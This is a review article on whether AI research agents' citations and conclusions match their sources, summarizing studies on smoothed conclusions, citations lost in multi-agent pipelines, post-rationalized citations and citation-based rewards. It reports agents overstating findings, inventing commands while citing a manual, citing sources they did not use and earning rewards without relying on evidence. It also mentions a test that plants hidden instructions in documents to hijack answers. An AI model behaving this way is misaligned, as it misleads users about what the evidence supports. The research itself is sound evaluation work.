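The table gives the results for the 65 ResearcherBench questions.

| System | Mean score | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more | Documents per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol 5.6 | 1.93 | 27% | 2% | 9.9 |
| Luna 5.6 | 1.95 | 29% | 3% | 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 52% | 4% | 18.8 |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55% | 12% | 9.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 60% | 6% | 21.6 |
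| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61% | 7% | 17.4 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | 35% | 39.2 |

The other three question sets gave similar results. The share of materially smoothed conclusions was at least 22% for every system, and it ranged from 85% to 93% for Gemini.

These scores don't follow the open rates. QUEST visited far more of its cited pages than Luna opened, but it smoothed almost twice as large a share of its conclusions. One likely reason is that QUEST's helper model selects extracts that match what QUEST is looking for, and may well leave out opposing evidence. Opus fetched almost none of its cited pages and did about as well as QUEST. But the systems differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of reading.

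Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, though the rank correlation of 0.37 narrowly misses statistical significance. The scoring method could itself produce this pattern, because every extra document is another place for the skeptical pass to find objections. But that effect should also appear among reports from the same system, where the correlation was only 0.03, so Gemini's poor result probably isn't an artefact of its long source lists.

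Singha Roy and colleagues describe three recurring patterns. In unsupported composition, an agent combines separate findings into a conclusion that no source tested. In scope expansion, it takes a result from one setting and drops the conditions attached to it. In premature closure, it writes that something "definitively proves" a point that the sources leave open.

A Gemini report on fake GPS signals sent to mislead vehicles contains an example of unsupported composition. Gemini wrote that combining satellite positioning with motion sensors and laser-based map matching "ensures" that a fake signal "fundamentally cannot alter the physical reality of the road ahead". A fake signal can't change the road, but the question was whether the car would detect the fake signal. According to the cited documents, the combination makes positioning much harder to fool and often detects an attack, but it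 can still fail or respond late.

An agent's errors also depend on how the question is worded. If a user asks which of two approaches is more promising, the agent has to choose one, and it tends to drop qualifications to justify its choice. If the user asks for an overview of a topic, the agent may generalize from one finding to the whole field.

### Do people agree with the scores?

Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions with the same rubric as GPT-5, without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with the first researcher almost as often, giving the same score 56% of the time and a score within one point 93% of the time.

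Agreement was weaker at the threshold of 3. The first annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 had scored 3 or more, so a single flagged claim is fairly weak evidence of a real problem.

The annotators' claims came from three systems, and GPT-5 exaggerated the differences between them. It scored Gemini 1.33 points above Luna on average, while the first annotator's gap was 0.75. GPT-5 was more lenient than the annotator towards Luna, which is also an OpenAI model, and stricter towards the other two. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as judges, ranked the three systems in the same order, so favouritism can't explain the ranking.

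The absolute numbers depend heavily on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Luna a mean of 2.88 on these claims, while GPT-5 gave it 1.71. Quoting "29% of Luna's conclusions" without naming the judge would be unwise. Comparisons between conditions are safer when one judge scored them all in the same way.

Both annotators had also designed the study, and outsiders might have applied the rubric differently. Judging such claims is hard even for specialists. In *DeepFact* (2026), unassisted experts with PhD-level knowledge correctly judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with verifiable answers.

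### What happens when the model gets the full documents?

To test whether reading reduces smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 write new reports on 61 of the ResearcherBench questions under four conditions. In two, the models could search. In the other two, they could not search but received the full text of the documents that their original reports had cited. One condition in each pair added calibration instructions to the prompt, which told the model to state the setting in which a result was shown, point out disagreements between sources, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion than the sources establish, and avoid conclusive language unless the sources clearly justify it.

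| Condition | Luna: mean score | Luna: 3 or more | Sonnet 5: mean score | Sonnet 5: 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 1.95 | 29% | 2.54 | 61% |
| Search and instructions | 1.88 | 26% | 2.23 | 44% |
| Full documents | 1.80 | 23% | 2.38 | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 1.52 | 12% | 1.78 | 25% |

Material smoothing fell by more than half only when the models had both the instructions and the documents. For Luna, the instructions alone reduced it by about four percentage points and the documents alone by six, but together they reduced it by 17. For Sonnet 5, the instructions alone reduced it by 17 points, the documents alone by 10, and the two together by 36.

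This makes sense if the qualifications are in parts of the documents the models don't normally see. A model asked to state the conditions of a result can't do so if its snippet ends before them, and a model with the full text has little reason to look for them unless asked. The new reports were no emptier than the originals. Those written from full documents were 1.2 to 1.6 times as long, with only slightly fewer conclusions.

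Access to full text helped surprisingly little on its own. Sonnet 5 had the full text of its sources and still smoothed half its conclusions. Failure to open pages therefore can't fully explain the smoothing, and an auditor who finds that an agent opened every source it cited shouldn't assume that its conclusions are well calibrated.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from reading, because switching off search changed more than the amount of text. The models received a numbered set of documents and only had to write, without having to think of queries, choose among results or keep track of what they had found. They may have followed the calibration instructions better because they had less to do.

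The prompts also differed. In both document conditions, the prompt told the models to use only the supplied documents. The judge considers only the cited documents, so SmoothScore could mark a true statement as going beyond the evidence if Luna took it from its training or from a search result it didn't cite. The document prompt discouraged such statements, so the scores could have improved even if the models read no more carefully.

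A cleaner test would turn off search in every condition, then give some models the full documents and others only snippets from them, so that this would be the only difference between conditions.

The calibration instructions also resemble the scoring criteria, since telling a model not to combine findings into a stronger conclusion is close to telling it to avoid unsupported composition. Some of the gain may therefore come from cautious phrasing that the judge rewards. On the question about the LIMO and s1 papers, Luna's search report stated that LIMO appeared stronger in broad benchmark performance, and this scored 4. With the full documents, Luna added that the two studies weren't directly comparable because one used "greedy decoding" and the other "temperature-0", and this received the best score, 1. Both terms ordinarily mean the same setting, in which the model always picks the most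 probable next token. Luna may have been right to be careful about the comparison, but its example didn't support the caveat.

Calibration can also make an answer less useful. Luna was asked how a system that keeps learning can preserve old knowledge. It first recommended soft protection of important parameters over permanent freezing, although some of its sources reported success with freezing. The revised report listed both among the possible methods and scored 1. It is more faithful to the sources, but it no longer includes a recommendation for a user who wants to know which method to choose.

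### Does showing more of each source help?

One smaller study comes closer to the cleaner test because it varied the amount of text and kept the rest of the agent fixed. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) built a research agent around a four-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a laptop. The agent wrote cited summaries for 63 tasks. Each task used a recent paper's title and abstract as the question, and the papers in its reference list as the evidence that a good answer should cite.

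Chaganti showed the model the first 400, 800, 1,200 or 1,500 characters of each source. The sources came from the agent's own retrieval in half the runs and from the paper's reference list in the other half. A separate model then judged whether each cited source supported the claim. Chaganti calls this "faithfulness", but it measures citation support.

| Characters shown per source | Claims supported, retrieved papers | Claims supported, papers from the reference list |
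|---|---|---|
| 400 | 44.6% | 36.7% |
| 800 | 55.4% | 51.3% |
| 1,200 | 57.2% | 52.4% |
| 1,500 | 58.1% | 58.0% |

Support rose with the amount of text, and most of the gain came between 400 and 800 characters. With a second judge from a different model family, support also rose, from 44% to 61% for retrieved papers and from 42% to 65% for papers from the reference list. The judges agreed on only 75% of individual claims, and nobody checked either against human readers, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the percentages.

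The range is narrow, since even 1,500 characters is only about 230 words, roughly a title and an abstract. The experiment therefore mostly compares part of an abstract with a whole one, and doesn't test what happens when a model gets the methods and limitations. Chaganti also always showed the beginning of the source, so the effect of more text is mixed up with the effect of text from further down. A control with passages from random positions would separate the two effects.

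Luna's median snippet of 585 characters falls in the range where support rose fastest. But Luna is a far more capable model and may draw better-supported claims from a short extract, so the gain probably wouldn't be the same size for Luna.

More text did nothing to help the small agent find the right papers. The share of the reference list that it cited is the product of two other shares:

$$\frac{|C \cap G|}{|G|} = \frac{|R \cap G|}{|G|} \times \frac{|C \cap G|}{|R \cap G|} \approx 0.43 \times 0.92 \approx 0.40$$

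Retrieval found only 43% of the relevant papers, however much of each paper the model saw, and the agent cited nearly all the relevant papers it retrieved. With 1,500 characters per source, it supported its claims about equally well whether or not it had the papers from the reference list. A report's citations can therefore support its claims reasonably well even when it relies on the wrong papers.

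Earlier studies found that giving models more text can make their results worse. According to Chaganti, *WebCiteS*, a 2024 study of Chinese search results, found that citation quality fell when full pages replaced curated snippets. Another study found that small models used the same evidence less when it was embedded in a long input. These findings are compatible with Chaganti's. A curated snippet is a passage somebody considered relevant, not just the first 400 characters of a text. The way an extract is chosen may matter as much as its length.

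Another experiment by Singha Roy and colleagues supports this. They asked Luna and Sonnet 5 to revise their ResearcherBench reports without searching, and GPT-5 graded the results against the benchmark's expert-written rubrics. With no new material, revision added 0.4 points to Luna's score and 1.1 to Sonnet 5's. The full cited documents added 4.1 and 9.7 points. The extracts that SmoothScore had collected from the same documents added 4.4 and 12.0, although they were a tenth to a fifth as long.

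Length can't explain most of the difference. The revised reports were two to three times as long as the drafts, which gave them more chances to satisfy a rubric, but reports revised without new material also grew by half or more and gained very little. The rubrics measure whether a report covers what experts expect, not smoothing. Short extracts worked as well as full documents when another model had first read the full text, looking for evidence on both sides. Search snippets don't come from that kind of reading, and neither do extracts that a helper model selects to fit the result an agent is looking for.

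### Where do summaries go wrong?

A snippet usually keeps the author's wording but omits most of the page, while a summary can cover the whole page but is in a model's words, which another model may then reword. Hirsch and colleagues measured what happens to text at each of these steps as it passes through the searchers, researchers and orchestrators of AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

Because they tested each component only against its own input, they could tell a component that invents something from one that faithfully repeats an earlier component's invention. For each sentence, GPT-5-mini copied out the passages in the input that supported it, and a program confirmed that the passages really appeared there. The judge then checked whether those passages had citations and whether the new sentence had kept them. A sentence could fail in one of four ways:

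- Hallucination: the input does not fully support the sentence.
- Uncited input reliance: the input supports the sentence, but only with the help of material that had no citation.
- Uncited output: the input had a citation, and the component dropped it.
- Insufficient citations: the sentence has a citation, but not all the ones it needs.

In one case, an AI-Q researcher noted that Berkshire Hathaway expected to keep most of its major holdings regardless of price, and cited the company's 1992 letter to shareholders. The orchestrator paraphrased the note accurately but left out the link, so the reader has no way to check the claim.

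Hirsch and colleagues ran the systems on 20 questions and sampled up to ten sentences per component for each question. The table gives the share of sampled outputs with a mistake.

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Summary of one page | none | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of several pages | 62.0% | none | none |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
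| Report draft by a separate writer | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

AI-Q's extracts and merged summaries aren't quite comparable, because an extract is copied text and can fail only by leaving out context that a reader needs, while a summary can fail in any of the four ways. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit are a fairer comparison, because their models summarized single pages in their own words and still made mistakes in only 0.9% and 14.9% of sentences, respectively.

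Tavily, a commercial search service, writes AI-Q's merged summaries. For each query, it returns three pages along with its own short answer. These summaries had a 62% error rate even though they merged only three pages. Some of the errors may be due to Tavily's model and not to merging, since nobody has tested that model on single pages in the same way. Model strength matters elsewhere in the table. AI-Q's researcher, which made the most mistakes of any AI-Q component, runs on a small open model, while the orchestrator runs on GPT-5.2.

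Two annotators independently labelled 50 of AI-Q's sentences, and a third person settled disagreements. The automatic method matched the final label 76% of the time. That is respectable for a choice among six labels, but about one in four of its verdicts is still open to dispute. The other two systems had no such check.

### Which component is to blame?

Not every mistake in an intermediate note reaches the reader. Hirsch and colleagues therefore traced the sentences in the final reports that lacked adequate citations backwards. They first checked each sentence against what the component that wrote the report had received. If they found a mistake, they assigned the error to that component. Otherwise, they repeated the test on the component that had produced the supporting passage.

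Of the errors traced in AI-Q, 84.7% began with the orchestrator, 14.8% with the researchers, and 0.4% with the merged summaries. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. The other 70% were citation mistakes, in which the orchestrator had a supporting passage but relied on uncited material or failed to pass on the citations. Many of AI-Q's errors therefore preserve a fact but lose its link to the source.

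The researchers made mistakes in 71% of their sentences but were assigned only 15% of the final errors, partly because the orchestrator doesn't use everything in their notes. The tracing rule also shifts errors towards the end of the process. If a researcher invents a statistic and the orchestrator repeats it without a link, the test stops at the missing link and never counts the invention against the researcher. The error is also assigned to the orchestrator when it uses a statement that a researcher failed to cite. The 84.7% assigned to the orchestrator is a good guide to where developers could catch errors, but it probably overstates how many began with the orchestrator.

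Errors that start early can be hard to notice, even when later components do their jobs correctly. In one AI-Q run, Tavily's answer stated that a new US Space Force office would share tracking data with NASA and allied partners through joint databases. None of the pages it summarised mentioned these commitments. A researcher agent repeated the database claim and attached the answer's links. The orchestrator then summarised the researcher's note accurately, kept the links, and added another article on the same office. The reader saw a cautious sentence citing three real news stories, none of which supported the database claim.

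Summarising can also hide a fabrication by making it vaguer. In another run, a researcher made up a procedure for scheduling computing capacity on Google's cloud, including commands that don't exist, and cited the official manual. An engineer who tried the commands would have found within a minute that they didn't work. But the orchestrator reduced them to a general remark about scheduled limits, which sounds plausible and is much harder to check.

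### How can developers keep facts tied to their sources?

Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original extracts in place of the researchers' notes. They also tried an even simpler repair, adding a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt that told it not to use information without a citation. The prompt change raised the share of sentences with adequate citations by about five percentage points, as much as the extracts had, but improved citation precision only about half as much. Neither repair noticeably changed a standard score for report quality.

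Nobody tested the two repairs together, but the combination would be worth trying because SmoothScore fell furthest when models had both better evidence and better instructions. The orchestrator could cite the extracts more accurately because they were exact, but it still depended on the researchers to choose the pages and on Tavily to select the text, a limit the figures don't measure.

Other developers keep the notes but restrict how components write them. In *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026), a researcher whose note draws on more than one page has to put a source marker on each fact and must not invent markers for pages it didn't list. The component that writes the report uses these markers to match facts to pages. This should prevent confusion over which sentence a link supports, but a researcher can still attach a valid marker to a fact that the page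 doesn't contain.

The prompt in *Dr.Credit* (2026) is stricter. It lets the agent use search results to find sources but requires every citation to refer to a page the agent successfully visited, which rules out citing a paper based only on its title or snippet. However, a model then extracts material from each page according to a goal the agent supplies, much as in QUEST, so the writer still doesn't see the whole page.

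Developers can also save the evidence itself, so that a reader or another model can check the answer later. The system in *PANINI-DR* (2026) records the evidence behind each finding. To test this record, its developers rebuilt answers using only the claims that the saved evidence supported, then scored them. The system led its strongest competitor by more on this test than on the ordinary scores. The developers also gave the same model the evidence saved by each of four systems, and it produced the best answers from PANINI-DR's. A system scores worse on both tests if it gets the right answer but doesn't save adequate evidence for it.

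Checking a report after the agent has written it is less promising. In a separate experiment with short reports, Chaganti had the small agent drop any claim that its cited source didn't support. The share of claims that were supported rose from 44% to 69%, but the share of relevant papers cited fell from 39% to 27%. Rewriting weak claims or moving their citations had similar results. The reports became more accurate mainly by containing less, since a check at that stage can't supply a passage the model never received.

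Reading every paper in full would be expensive and often unnecessary. The agent in *MuninAI* (2026) retrieves roughly 100 papers for a question and selects 25 to 30 to read in full. It can also keep a paper based on its abstract alone, and it records whether it read each source in full or relied on the abstract. If agents printed that record beside each citation, readers could see which claims rest on an abstract and check those first.

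## Did the cited source influence the answer?

A language model learns in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. If an agent retrieves a page containing this fact, answers "Berlin" and cites the page, the citation is correct, but the agent might have given the same answer without it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use this example to separate citation support, which they call correctness, from citation faithfulness. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from documents that a search has found.)

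A model that post-rationalizes, settling on an answer before finding a source for it, might cite a page that gives Berlin as Germany's capital or, if it only matches words, a page about Berlin's nightlife. A reader who opens the nightlife page will see the mistake, but a reader who opens the page about the capital will see nothing wrong, even though that page didn't influence the answer.

Under Wallat and colleagues' definition, a faithfully cited source must both support the claim and have influenced it. A source that the model misread would fail, even if the claim came directly from it. Judging support and influence separately is more useful, because someone investigating a false claim wants to find the source that the model misread.

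### Planting words in another passage

Researchers can't directly observe whether a model relied on a source, so they change the documents and see how the output changes. If a model cites a passage because it used that passage, adding irrelevant text to a different one shouldn't change which passage it cites, provided the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this in December 2024 on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer from supplied documents.

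Researchers gave a language model real users' questions, each with five short passages from Wikipedia. They then took a phrase from the model's answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a passage the model had not cited for that phrase, and ran the model again. When they added the phrase to a random passage, the model cited that passage for it 12% of the time. The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

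The abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, which is easy to misread. In the variant with the highest rate, the model cited 57% of the doctored passages, counting only answers in which the original phrase reappeared. This doesn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations are post-rationalized. The paper's examples also include phrases with two or three citations, so the model may often have cited the doctored passage as well as the original. One doctored passage is about the largest living penguins, with "Emperor penguin" added at the end, and citing it is arguably reasonable.

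Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with tighter controls. They required Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so a new citation had to replace the old one. They copied the longest four-word phrase, by character count, from each cited sentence and appended it to a passage the answer had not cited.

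In one example, Khan and Bhuyan asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 summarized an episode of a Batman television series and didn't mention Ledger or the film. Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4 and ran the model again. It gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although the Ledger article was still there.

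To find out how much of this the planted words caused, they subtracted the rate at which the model cites the passage without them:

$$\text{Attributable rate} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{nothing planted})$$

The second term is zero in this variant because deleting the four words restores the original text. The model always picks the most probable next token, so it will repeat its original answer and citation. On one set of questions, the citation moved for 52 of 371 sentences, a rate of 14.0%.

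Subtracting the rate without planting matters more in another variant, in which they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Because of that choice, the rate without planting was 100%. With planting, the model cited the passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, so these high rates are not evidence that the planted words led to the citations. Wallat and colleagues looked for citations attached to the phrase itself, so this objection has less force against their 55%.

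The table gives the attributable rates for uncited passages. The last three columns cover search agents that other researchers trained from the same base model.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
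| RAGTruth | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The first three sets use Wikipedia passages. Khan and Bhuyan put the base model's rate on these sets at roughly one in seven, but their counts add up to 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. The rate is much lower on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages and leads to longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference explains the lower rate.

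### Does training on correct answers help?

The three agents learned to search by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards the agent when its final answer matches a known correct one. R-Search also earned rewards for steps in its search. None of the three had a detectably lower rate than the base model, which isn't surprising, since they earned the same reward whichever passage they cited. R-Search had a higher rate on all four sets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, at 3.0 percentage points.

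The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points, which is half the starting rate of 14%. For Search-R1 on NQ, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2. The results are good evidence that rewarding correct answers doesn't come close to eliminating the behavior, but they don't rule out a moderate improvement or worsening.

The agents' developers also trained them further on search tasks, so rewards are not the only difference between the agents and the base model. Researchers would need a model trained on the same material without reinforcement learning to isolate its effect.

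### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that in the Ledger example the model cited a source it had not used. That is probably true of passage 4, but the model may still have used passage 1. The test can't distinguish between two explanations. The model may have known the answer from training, or it may have taken Ledger's name from the article and then cited the passage whose wording best matched its sentence. In the second case, the article influenced the answer and only the passage number was wrong.

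They also raise the possibility that the model was following instructions. The prompt told it to answer using only the passages, and after the planting, passage 4 contained part of the answer. They have not checked by hand how often this explanation fits.

An unchanged citation doesn't prove that the model relied on the source either. A model that already knows who played the Joker might cite the Ledger article because of its title, and four stray words elsewhere might not change that. The 14% measures how easily matching text attracts a citation, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on post-rationalization. It is still a concern, because web pages often copy phrases from one another.

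These were also small models tested under artificial conditions. Each had five fixed passages and could not search, although the three agents had learned to search over several turns. The models answered "I don't know" to 15–52% of questions, depending on the model and question set. Khan and Bhuyan also excluded answers that broke the citation format. The planted words always came at the end of the passage, where they may have been unusually noticeable. A much larger agent that works through dozens of pages could have a very different rate.

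### Removing a source

A more direct test is to delete a source and see whether the model still produces the claim. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) developed a method based on this idea in *ContextCite*. They call a source contributive if it caused the model to write a statement, and corroborative if it supports the statement. Ordinary citation checks test whether a source is corroborative, while removal tests show whether it is contributive.

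Suppose that in the invented drug trial, the model's context contains a snippet of the press release with the 30 percent figure, but only the title of the trial report. The model writes that the drug reduced admissions by 30 percent and cites the trial report. The probability that it writes this sentence is 0.90 with both the snippet and the title in context, 0.88 without the title, and 0.10 without the snippet. The claim evidently came from the press release rather than the cited report.

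Now suppose that the search also returned a news story with the same figure.

| Text removed | Probability of the sentence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
| Press release | 0.90 |
| News story | 0.90 |
| Press release and news story | 0.10 |

If two sources give the same figure and a researcher removes one at a time, neither will appear to matter, because the model can take the figure from the other. The researcher has to remove both to see that the model depended on them.

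ContextCite handles this better by removing many random combinations of sources. It typically runs 32 trials, each time dropping each source with probability one half and recording the probability *p* that the language model generates the original statement. It then fits a linear model in which each source's weight is its estimated effect on the statement's log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In the example, the log odds are 2.2 when at least one of the two sources remains and −2.2 when both are missing, a difference of 4.4. The press release affects the log odds only when the news story is missing, which happens in about half the trials, so its weight is about 2.2.

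With *k* sources that contain the same fact, the weight of each becomes

$$w = \frac{4.4}{2^{k-1}}$$

If five news sites had copied the figure and the press release had dropped out of the results, each site would get a weight of less than 0.3. The fitting method also pushes small weights towards zero. A random removal would drop all five sites only one time in 32, so with the usual number of trials, the figure would be missing from about one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the linear model may fail when many sources contain the same information.

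If the model learned a fact in training, even a page that supports that fact will get a low weight, because the model can write the sentence without any source.

The method can also miss indirect influence. Suppose a document gives someone's birth year as 1990, and the model writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Removing the document may not affect the second sentence, because the model can work out the age from the first. The same problem would occur on a larger scale with a research agent that has already copied a fact into its notes. Deleting the source page afterwards would change the answer little, even though the fact came from that page.

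To test whether ContextCite correctly identifies what caused an answer, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in the documents to take control of the model's answer. Because they knew which text was responsible, they could check the weights ContextCite assigned. The method ranked the hidden instruction first in 85% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the type of attack. Most of their tests used models with at most eight billion parameters. The method takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer once, and it requires the probability the model assigns to its original answer.

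### When two pages contain the same fact

Redundant sources also raise the question of which one an agent cites. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 129 everyday questions with web search and saved everything it received. They found 113 pairs in which both pages came from the same search and supported the same fact. They rewrote one page in each pair twice, once in continuous prose and once with headings, lists or tables. They kept the other saved material unchanged and had the model write its final answer again with each version.

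The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer than the prose version (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84). In one pair, both pages said a passport must be valid for six months. The model never cited the rewritten page when it was in prose, but cited it three or four times when it was structured. It cited the other page in every run.

The total number of citations didn't increase reliably, and the other page in the pair lost almost none, so the structured page seems to have gained citations at the expense of sources outside the pair. It was also 4.5 points more likely to receive at least one citation, but this could be due to chance.

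The wording of the two versions differed slightly, so layout may not fully explain the result. Selvam and Ghosh also turned the prose version into a list, with one sentence per line and no change in wording. This increased the chance of a citation across all the pairs but reduced it in a repeated subset, so publishers shouldn't expect much from adding bullet points.

The order of search results affected citations less than the raw citation rates suggest. The model cited 85.1% of pages that first appeared at the top of a list and 42.8% of those in fifth place, but search engines put more relevant pages higher, so this gap also reflects relevance. When Selvam and Ghosh swapped the two pages in a pair, the higher position gave a page a 7.9-point advantage, and in a separate set of 56 pairs it made no difference on average.

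These experiments measure how often the model cites each page, not how much it relies on them. A page with clear headings would deserve its extra citations if it had more influence on the answer. In a later check, the answers stated the facts shared by both pages about equally often under either version, so the model was mostly stating the same facts and citing one page more often for them.

In a planting or removal test on a commercial agent, a citation that moves or disappears in a single rerun is very weak evidence. When Selvam and Ghosh regenerated 120 answers without changing anything, the model's decision on whether to cite the page changed in 15% of cases. That is about as large as the highest rate Khan and Bhuyan found for the base model, and they could measure that rate only because their setup removed randomness from the output.

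### Evidence that agents retrieve but don't use

An agent can also find relevant material and not use it in its answer. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) built DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 questions chosen because they tend to cause errors. They used it to test research agents from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, Grok and Salesforce, and reconstructed most of the traces from what the products' web pages displayed.

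They divided the retrieved text into chunks, grouped similar chunks together, and ranked the groups by relevance to the question. A group counts as used if at least one of its chunks supports a claim the agent made. Each ignored group receives a penalty:

$$\text{Penalty} = \frac{\text{chunks in the group} \times \text{lower-ranked groups used}}{\text{relevance rank}}$$

If an agent ignores the second most relevant group, which has six chunks, but uses three less relevant ones, the penalty is 6 × 3 / 2 = 9. The final score is the total penalty divided by the worst possible total. Scores ranged from 0.10 for Salesforce's agent to 0.48 for Grok, with OpenAI's at 0.31, but 0.48 doesn't mean Grok ignored 48% of its evidence.

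Salesforce's agent did best on this measure but cited the wrong page most often. For 21% of its claims, the cited page offered no support but another page it had retrieved did. OpenAI's agent had the lowest rate of this error, at 7%.

The agents used fewer chunks from later searches, even when those searches returned more relevant pages. Zhan and colleagues think the agents settle on early findings and stop paying attention. The researchers also report that agents prefer repeated information. Among the most relevant groups, agents ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. If agents do favor whatever many pages repeat, they are making a mistake historians warn about, which is to treat several accounts copied from a single witness as independent evidence.

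However, the scoring rule could produce much of that difference by itself. A larger group is more likely to contain a chunk that supports some claim. If every chunk had a 5% chance of doing so, an agent would appear to ignore 90% of groups with two chunks but only 66% of groups with eight, even if it had no preference for either size.

A deeper problem with the definition of "used" is that it includes any chunk that supports a claim, even if the model already knew the claim from training. A chunk that supports no claim in the trace counts as ignored, even if it led the agent to a better search. DeepHalluBench can therefore show that an agent left relevant material out of its claims, but not which material shaped them. To find that out, researchers would have to remove sources and rerun the agents.

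### Can rewards for citations make them faithful?

If rewards for correct answers don't improve citations, developers can reward the citations as well. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) did this for medical questions in *MedAgent-R1*, using the same small Qwen model that Khan and Bhuyan tested. After they first trained it on example runs, 16.5% of its claims either had no citation or cited a passage that didn't support them. Further training that rewarded only correct answers raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but also raised the share of uncited or unsupported claims to 31.8%.

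They then made the reward for a correct answer depend on the citations. A second model scores from 0 to 1 how well each claim's cited passage supports it. If every claim scores above 0.7, the agent receives 1 point for a correct answer plus half the average support score. If any claim falls short, it gets nothing for the correct answer and loses 0.25 points. A correct answer whose three claims score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 would therefore earn −0.25, while raising the last claim to 0.9 would bring the total to 1.45. (Two smaller terms reward relevant searches and discourage unnecessary ones.)

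With this reward, only 4.7% of claims lacked a supporting citation, and accuracy was 75.1%. One example involved a patient with diabetes and a previous heart attack. The agent trained only on correct answers recommended a suitable drug but wrote, without a citation, that it reduced major cardiovascular events by 38%. The trial had found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The agent trained with the new reward searched for the trial and reported the 38% correctly.

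Chen and colleagues call this property faithfulness, but their reward only checks whether the cited passage supports the answer. An agent could still answer from memory, then find a passage that agrees and get the full reward. They acknowledge that their method can't enforce causal faithfulness, which would require the passage to have influenced the answer.

They also have some evidence that reliance increased. When they replaced the retrieved passages with passages for unrelated questions, accuracy fell by 16.6 points for the agent trained with the citation reward and by 5.2 points for the one trained only on correct answers. The exact drops are uncertain because the baseline accuracies match the averages on the full test sets, while the replacement test used a sample of 800 questions. That can't explain the gap of more than 11 points between the two drops, since both agents faced the same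 sample.

The citation reward therefore seems to have made the agent's answers depend more on what it retrieved. But the researchers replaced all the passages at once, so the test can't show whether each cited passage influenced the claim beside it. Greater dependence is also a disadvantage when the agent has no evidence. In that case it scored 54.6%, while the agent trained only on correct answers scored 67.8%.

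Other developers have designed similar rewards. The agents in *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) earn credit for each step of a multi-step question if they name the right person or thing, cite pages that support the step, and connect it to the final answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) rewards agents for citing everything needed to derive the answer and penalizes irrelevant citations, so that agents don't simply cite every document they retrieved. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), faithfulness means that the agent's written reasoning agrees with the information it retrieved. All three reward some form of agreement between the agent's text and the documents, which an agent can achieve without relying on the documents.

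Khan and Bhuyan suggest using their planting test during training and penalizing the model whenever a citation follows the planted words. This would target the behavior more directly, but a model might just learn to ignore odd fragments at the end of a passage.

Rewarding a model for relying on a source would require removing the cited source and checking whether the model becomes less likely to make the claim. But a model that can name the capital of Germany from memory could never earn that reward by citing a page about it, and might learn to leave the citation out. Wallat and colleagues would accept this, since they think a model that answers from memory should cite itself or nothing. Many readers would still prefer a link so they can check the answer.

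## Do agents prefer primary documents to later accounts of them?

Agents don't seem to prefer primary documents unless told to. They mostly choose among the pages their search tools return, which include many blogs and company websites. The evidence is indirect, because the large studies sort cited pages by who published them, not by whether they are primary documents or later accounts.

Anthropic described how it built Claude's Research agent in *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic says human testers noticed early agents consistently choosing content farms over more authoritative sources that ranked lower in search results, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Content farms are sites full of cheap articles written to rank highly in search engines. Anthropic says that adding advice on judging source quality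 to the agents' prompts helped, but the passage gives no before-and-after figures.

A personal blog can be an authoritative source. If a programmer explains on her blog why she designed a tool a certain way, the blog is the primary source on her reasons.

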